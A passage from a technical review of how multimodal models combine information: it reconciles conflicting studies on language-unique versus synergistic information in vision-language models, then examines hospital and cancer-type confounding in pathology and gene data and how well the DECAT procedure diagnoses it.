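The conflict between high synergy and 82% language-unique information may arise because the studies define sources differently. When the sources are the inputs to the model that judges whether a caption fits a photograph, they provide one bit of synergistic information about its answer. Suppose the middle layers compare the two inputs and store "fits" or "does not fit" at the caption positions, while the photograph positions still hold only the table's material. If the sources are instead the late hidden states, the caption positions predict the answer perfectly and the photograph positions do not predict it at all. The same computation is then measured as one bit of language-unique information and no synergy.

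"Language-unique" in Wu and colleagues' study therefore refers to a place in the network. All three studies include LLaVA-1.5-7B, so differences between models cannot be the only reason for the disagreement:

| Study | Sources | Target | Result for LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amit and colleagues | Text and image embeddings inside the model | Output embeddings | Text has 58% of the unique information on GQA |
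| Xiu and colleagues | Text and image inputs, each replaced by noise in turn | Chosen option | Synergy is the largest term after training |
| Wu and colleagues | Hidden states at question and image positions | Logit of the correct answer | About 82% is language-unique on GQA |

The difference in sources can reconcile Xiu and colleagues' result with Wu and colleagues', but it doesn't explain why Amit and colleagues' results differ from Wu and colleagues', since both used internal embeddings from the same model and questions from the same data set. If we apply Amit and colleagues' score to Wu and colleagues' averages, the text's share is 93% instead of 58%. On science questions, Amit and colleagues also found that the unique information from text and image stayed fairly stable across LLaVA's layers, while Wu and colleagues found large changes. The target, the questions and the estimator must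 account for some of these differences.

The attention-blocking test should show whether the language-unique bits came from the image. In LLaVA, the question follows the image, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Blocking attention from the question to the image in every layer should leave the question positions with little or no image content. If their information about the answer had come from the image, it should have fallen sharply.

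| Kind of question | Language-unique bits, normal | Language-unique bits, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 21.48 | 23.14 |
| Logical selection | 14.09 | 14.63 |
| Open question about an attribute | 27.98 | 30.63 |
| Comparison of attributes | 23.23 | 23.14 |
| Choice of attribute | 13.73 | 13.27 |
| Choice of category | 14.17 | 13.79 |

The largest fall is 3.3%, and three of the values rise. For spatial relations, the sharp rise in the late layers also occurred with the route blocked. The test therefore does not support the claim that these bits are translated visual evidence.

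The question may supply many of them. The target is the size of a logit, and the wording of a question could predict how confident a model usually is, whatever the photograph shows. But the test doesn't prove this either, because blocking attention changes the target: the modified model produces new logits, which may depend more on the question than the original ones did. So the 82% is compatible with the model relying heavily on the image, but Wu and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that it does.

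The pattern may also be specific to these models. *GeoPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms by direction instead of position. It defines vision-unique information as lying along directions in the hidden space that image tokens occupy and text tokens do not. InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision had stronger vision-unique components in late layers than three other models. Amplifying the image tokens along these directions raised accuracy by an average of 7.63% in relative terms across 22 models and 14 benchmarks. This shows that the models can use more information from these directions, but not how much their original answers relied on it.

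To test the translation explanation more directly, a researcher could ask a model the same question about a photograph of a glass table and one of a wooden table, then copy the hidden states at the question positions from the wooden-table run into the glass-table run. Because the question is the same, those states can differ only because of the photographs. If the answer changes from "glass" to "wood", the question positions were carrying visual evidence that the model used.

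## Telling shared signal from a shared confounder

A shared part can pass every independence check and still encode a confounder. Suppose two hospitals each treat half of all patients, and 80% of tumours are aggressive at hospital A but only 20% at hospital B. The hospitals stain their slides and store their tissue differently, so the hospital can be identified from either the slide or the gene data. Suppose neither contains any other information about the tumour. Each then carries 0.28 bits about aggressiveness, PID counts all of it as redundancy, and an ideal shared part encodes only the hospital.

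A model that predicts from this part has an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with an aggressive tumour above a random patient with a mild one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. Within one hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The hospital is a confounder, but statistically it is shared information like any other. Separation methods can't be expected to remove it, because they are designed to keep whatever the modalities have in common.

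### Hospitals leave traces in both modalities

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise which institution had submitted a slide to TCGA, the tumour collection that DIMAFx also uses. Its average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer type. A network that saw only clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of this performance. Standardising the slides' colours left the AUROC above 0.85.

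Howard and colleagues then predicted 58 features, such as mutations and tumour stage, using two data splits. One mixed institutions across the training and test data, and the other kept each institution in only one of them. Separating the institutions lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 features that had been predictable no longer were.

Confounding persists in large pretrained models. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them and found that all were sensitive to technical differences between medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that co-led the study, reports that the hospital can be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy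 tissue. Correcting the features afterwards reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

Stable accuracy does not rule out scanner effects. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same slides were imaged on different scanners. The AUROC barely changed, but the calibration of the predicted probabilities shifted.

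*Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* describes how processing batch, sequencing depth and tumour purity affect TCGA's gene expression data. The same institutions supplied the tissue for the slides and for the sequencing, so a multimodal model can detect signs of the institution in both types of data.

### How DECAT reaches a diagnosis

If the hospital is recorded, researchers can keep hospitals apart, as Howard and colleagues did. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) presents DECAT, a procedure meant to detect confounding even when the confounder is unknown. DECAT takes a frozen representation of each modality and a yes-or-no label. For each modality, it returns one of four diagnoses (shared, spurious, modality-specific or no signal), or "indeterminate" if the evidence is insufficient.

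DECAT needs three patient cohorts that were not used to train the encoders: a reference cohort and two others, B and C. It makes five measurements and compares each with a permutation baseline, the range of values obtained when the data are randomly shuffled.

| Measurement | Calculation | What DECAT shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Similarity of a patient's slide and gene representations, minus the similarity between different patients | Which slide belongs to which genes |
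| Prototype consistency | Whether a patient is equally close to a typical example from either modality | Which slide belongs to which genes |
| Localisation | AUROC of a probe on the shared part, minus AUROC of a probe on the specific part | Labels |
| Transfer | Rank correlation, in cohort C, between a probe trained on the reference cohort and one trained on B | Labels |
| Stability | How differently B and C are distributed along the probe's scale | Membership of B and C |

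The stability measurement gives each patient in B and C a position from 0 to 1, equal to the share of reference patients with the same or a lower probe score. It then computes the average distance the positions in B would have to move to match those in C. A large distance means the prediction is unstable.

A separate test checks whether any probe predicts the label better than probes trained on shuffled labels. DECAT then applies its rules in a fixed order:

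1. **Spurious**, if the prediction transfers but is unstable.
2. **Shared**, if the label is predictable, the modalities agree, the signal is mainly in the shared part, and the prediction transfers and is stable.
3. **Modality-specific**, if the label is predictable, the signal is mainly in the specific part, and the prediction transfers and is stable.
4. **No signal**, if the label is not predictable.
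5. **Indeterminate** in all other cases.

The output includes prototype consistency, but these rules don't use it. "Spurious" comes first because a confounder can be in the shared part or a modality-specific part, so localisation cannot rule it out.

An entangled model has no separate parts, so DECAT skips localisation for it. The agreement measurement does not use the label, and a model trained to match slides with genes will normally pass it for every task. Any label that such a model predicts stably therefore counts as shared. The entangled models' failure to detect modality-specific signal in the results below follows from DECAT's rules.

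*Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, a 2025 paper on contrastive training, found that image representations keep much information that the paired input lacks. A slide's CLIP vector can therefore predict a label from information that only the slide contains, and nothing in the vector identifies that information as slide-specific.

### What happened when the right answer was known

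Steiner and colleagues first simulated slides and gene data from known sources:

$$x_{\text{slide}} = F s + G u + H c + \text{noise}.$$

Here $s$ is shared biology, $u$ is biology that only the slide records, and $c$ is the confounder. The matrices $F$, $G$ and $H$ set how strongly and in what pattern each source appears in the slide. The gene data are modeled the same way, with the same $s$ and $c$ but their own matrices and specific biology. In the training cohort, $s$ and $c$ have the same distribution and both enter both modalities, so the confounder differs from shared biology only in its somewhat smaller weight. It can be identified only because its average shifts in cohort B and shifts 20% further in cohort C.

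They generated 365 data sets and trained seven models on each, for a total of 2,555 trained models. The entangled models were CCA and CLIP, and the separated models were a simplified JIVE and DisentangledSSL at four separation strengths. The table shows how often DECAT gave the correct diagnosis with 1,000 patients per cohort and a moderate or strong signal. Where two models have the same range, that range spans the results of both.

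| Source of the label | CCA | CLIP | JIVE | DisentangledSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared biology | 95–98% | 95–98% | 88–96% | 37–86% |
| Confounder | 23–45% | 58–83% | 23–45% | 58–83% |
| Slide-specific biology | 0% | 0% | 92–96% | 22–94% |
| Nothing | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |

Separation clearly helps with modality-specific signal, but it does not help DECAT recognise a confounder. DECAT does this as well with CLIP as with DisentangledSSL, and as badly with CCA as with JIVE. Separation does change the kind of error DECAT makes. Across all tasks whose label did not come from shared biology, DECAT wrongly reported shared signal in 22% of cases for CCA, 10% for CLIP and almost none for the separated models. When it missed a confounder in a separated model, it nearly always returned "indeterminate".

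These rates depend on the strength of the confounder. When Steiner and colleagues doubled the confounder's weight, DECAT identified the confounder almost every time, but it hardly ever identified shared biology in the separated models, because the confounder had contaminated their shared parts.

### Why more data made the errors more frequent

For CCA, the rate of false shared claims rose from nearly zero with 50 patients per cohort to 22% with 1,000. It also rose with the strength of the signal, from 1% to 24%.

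If a label depends only on slide-specific biology, a probe with 50 patients often does no better than it would on shuffled labels, so DECAT reports no signal or "indeterminate". Both results miss the signal, but neither attributes it to the wrong source. With 1,000 patients, the probe clearly beats the baseline and the prediction transfers. The prediction is also stable because nothing relevant shifts between the cohorts, so DECAT can only diagnose the signal in an entangled model as "shared", even though it is slide-specific. The extra patients provide stronger evidence that a signal exists, but not of where it comes from. In a separated model, they also make the comparison between the two parts more precise.

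DECAT's results for separated and entangled models differ most when shared, slide-specific and gene-specific biology contribute about equally and no single diagnosis is right. With 1,000 patients, DECAT returned "indeterminate" in 90–95% of these cases for separated models, but gave a specific diagnosis in at least 90% for entangled ones.

A user could catch some of the false claims by comparing the modalities. In the simulation, the genes contain nothing about a slide-specific label, so DECAT should usually report "no signal" for the genes and "shared" for the slides. DECAT allows this combination because one measurement may fail to capture a shared signal, but the result should make the user suspicious. The comparison does not help against a confounder present in both modalities.

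### Tests on 8,979 cancer patients

For real data, Steiner and colleagues used slides and gene activity from 8,979 TCGA patients with 32 types of cancer. Two pretrained networks turned each slide and each gene profile into a vector. The researchers trained the same seven models on the vectors of 4,938 patients and used the remaining patients as test cohorts.

Nobody knows the true source of a signal in real patients, so they constructed labels. A "confounded" label says whether a patient is above or below the median on one of the directions that CCA finds, which partly follow cancer type. With patients assigned to the cohorts at random, DECAT gave these diagnoses for the confounded labels:

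| Model | Shared (false claim) | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 94% | 0.5% |
| CLIP | 92% | 1.6% |
| JIVE | 72% | 22% |
| DisentangledSSL, strong separation | 19–21% | 43–70% |

Across all label types, DECAT returned "indeterminate" for 4–5% of tasks with the entangled models, 24% with JIVE and 51–69% with DisentangledSSL. Fewer false claims therefore came with many more undiagnosed tasks.

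The 92–94% is weaker evidence against entangled models than it appears. Random assignment gives all cohorts a similar mix of cancer types, so the stability test had almost no chance of detecting the confounder. Elsewhere in the study, labels made in the same way serve as examples of truly shared signal. For the first CCA direction, DECAT returned "shared" 97–98% of the time with CCA, CLIP and JIVE, and the study counts this as a success. JIVE's 72% also shows that separating shared from modality-specific representations does not by itself protect against the confounder, since JIVE's shared part is the same as CCA's.

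When Steiner and colleagues instead filled cohort C with patients who scored high on the first CCA direction, DECAT classified the label as spurious almost every time for CCA and JIVE, 92–97% of the time for strongly separated DisentangledSSL, and never for CLIP. Whether a model is entangled or separated cannot explain this result, because CCA is entangled and JIVE is not.

The evidence is clearer for gene-specific labels, which came from the variation left in the gene data after JIVE removed the shared directions. DECAT never classified these labels as modality-specific when used with CCA or CLIP. It misclassified them as shared in at most 0.3% of cases when used with strongly separated DisentangledSSL.

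### Tumour mutational burden

Tumour mutational burden is the number of mutations per million bases of a tumour's DNA. Steiner and colleagues trained a probe on CLIP's slide representation to predict whether a patient's burden was above the median. Cancer type explains 44% of the variation in burden among these patients. The probe's AUROC was 0.24 lower when calculated using only comparisons between patients with the same type of cancer.

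Cancer type plays the same role here as the hospital in the opening example. In a mixed group, many comparisons pair a patient from a high-burden cancer with one from a low-burden cancer, and a probe can get these right from tissue type alone. Tissue type doesn't help it compare patients who have the same cancer.

The fall was only 0.08 for age and 0.06 for mutations in the gene TP53, although cancer type explains more of the variation in TP53 mutations (34%) than in age (27%). The strength of the link between a label and cancer type is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on cancer type to predict that label.

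Cancer type is real biology, and a model that uses it makes correct predictions in a group of patients with different cancers, so calling it "spurious" is harsh. But a doctor already knows the patient's cancer type and wants to know how this tumour differs from others of the same type.

Cancer type is also hard to separate from the hospital, because each tissue source site code in TCGA covers a single cancer type. Comparing only patients from the same site therefore removes both influences at once. When Steiner and colleagues did this with five pathology models, the AUROC for mutational burden fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.60–0.69.

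### Does a "spurious" diagnosis mean confounding?

The falls in AUROC are good evidence of confounding, but calculating them required the cancer types. DECAT is supposed to detect confounding without that information. To test this, Steiner and colleagues gradually filled cohort C with patients from the top quarter for mutational burden. DECAT classified the signal as spurious more and more often, and the rate levelled off when these patients made up about 40% of the cohort. The AUROC in cohort C did not reveal the confounding.

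DECAT would also reject a perfect predictor in this test. Suppose slides revealed every patient's exact mutational burden, in every cancer and hospital. Cohort B's patients would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the reference scale. A cohort C drawn entirely from the top quarter would lie between 0.75 and 1, an average distance of 0.375 from B. Shuffling several hundred patients would almost never produce a distance that large. Two separately trained probes would also agree on the ranking, so DECAT would diagnose a spurious signal even though there is no confounding.

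Steiner and colleagues also compared 16 cancer genes across the five pathology models. Genes with more "spurious" diagnoses had larger falls in AUROC within cancer types, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. Probe strength could explain much of this pattern, because a strong probe transfers more reliably, which DECAT requires for a "spurious" diagnosis, and its AUROC also has further to fall.

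Their results within breast cancer support this explanation. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) showed that molecular markers depend strongly on each other and on visible features of the tumour, so models learn mixtures of them. For example, mutations in the gene CDH1 are closely tied to lobular cancer, which has a distinctive growth pattern. Steiner and colleagues tested whether models could still predict a mutation within one such group. The diagnoses in the table come from the mix of patients that produced the most "spurious" results.

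| Model and mutation | AUROC, all breast cancers | AUROC within the group | Diagnosed as spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH, TP53 (no oestrogen receptor) | 0.788 | 0.657 | 68% |
| UNI, TP53 (no oestrogen receptor) | 0.790 | 0.641 | 0% |
| CONCH, CDH1 (lobular) | 0.846 | 0.509 | 56% |
| TITAN, CDH1 (lobular) | 0.891 | 0.488 | 8% |

CONCH and UNI depend on the oestrogen receptor to a similar degree, yet only CONCH's signal counts as spurious. TITAN has the largest fall but one of the lowest rates of "spurious" diagnoses. Steiner and colleagues acknowledge that these rates partly reflect how well the probes transfer. In nearly all the remaining cases DECAT returned "indeterminate", so it rarely cleared a spurious signal by mistake. But a "spurious" diagnosis in such a test mainly shows that the signal transfers and that the cohort has changed along the direction the probe uses. A separate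 check is needed to establish whether a confounder is responsible.

### The best separation strength differed between simulated and real data

Steiner and colleagues gave DisentangledSSL's two separation penalties, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the same weight and varied it from 0.01 to 10. In the simulation, false claims of shared signal stayed at about zero at every weight, and detection of modality-specific signal was better at lower weights. With strong penalties, some of that signal ended up in the shared representation.

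The order was reversed on TCGA. With weights of 0.01 and 0.1, DECAT produced false shared claims in 29–32% of tasks and detected no modality-specific signal. Weights of 1 and 10 reduced the false claims to 12%. Steiner and colleagues also report 92–100% detection of modality-specific signal at these higher weights, but that rate can only apply to some labels, because DECAT returned "indeterminate" for 76–79% of the gene-specific tasks.

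They suggest that the simulation was too simple. It made the confounder independent of shared biology, whereas in real patients cancer type is correlated with both. They recommend starting with a weight of at least 1 and reporting how the diagnosis changes across several weights. A simulation is evidently not a safe way to choose the weight for real patients.

### Confounders that DECAT misses

DECAT can detect a confounder only if it differs between cohorts B and C. In the simulation, Steiner and colleagues made the shift between the cohorts point in a random direction, unrelated to the part of the confounder that predicted the label. Correct diagnoses of confounding fell from about 45% to 4–5%. For entangled models, the share of confounded tasks that DECAT called shared rose from 22% to 72%. For separated models, that share stayed at zero, and DECAT called 86% of the tasks "indeterminate".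 If both test cohorts come from hospitals with the same scanner, we can't tell from a stable prediction what will happen on another scanner.

Proxies, which arise when a technical trace mixes with real biology inside a modality, are even harder to diagnose. For example, a hospital's stain may exaggerate the tissue features that predict the outcome. DECAT correctly diagnosed only 5–20% of these cases. Part of the proxy may lie in directions that do not change between the cohorts. The probes are also linear, so they can miss what a more flexible probe would detect.

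Localisation also requires a representation of each modality that the other has not influenced, so it does not work for models with early fusion, such as LXMERT. For these models, DECAT can still test whether predictions transfer and are stable, but it cannot separate shared signal from modality-specific signal.

All the real patients in the study had cancer and came from TCGA. Confounders may behave differently in other diseases, or in photographs and captions. Even a correct "shared" diagnosis means only that both modalities support a prediction that stayed stable in the cohorts tested. A confounder that both modalities record would give the same result if it did not change between those cohorts, so the analysis is worth repeating within each known hospital, scanner and cancer type that has enough patients.
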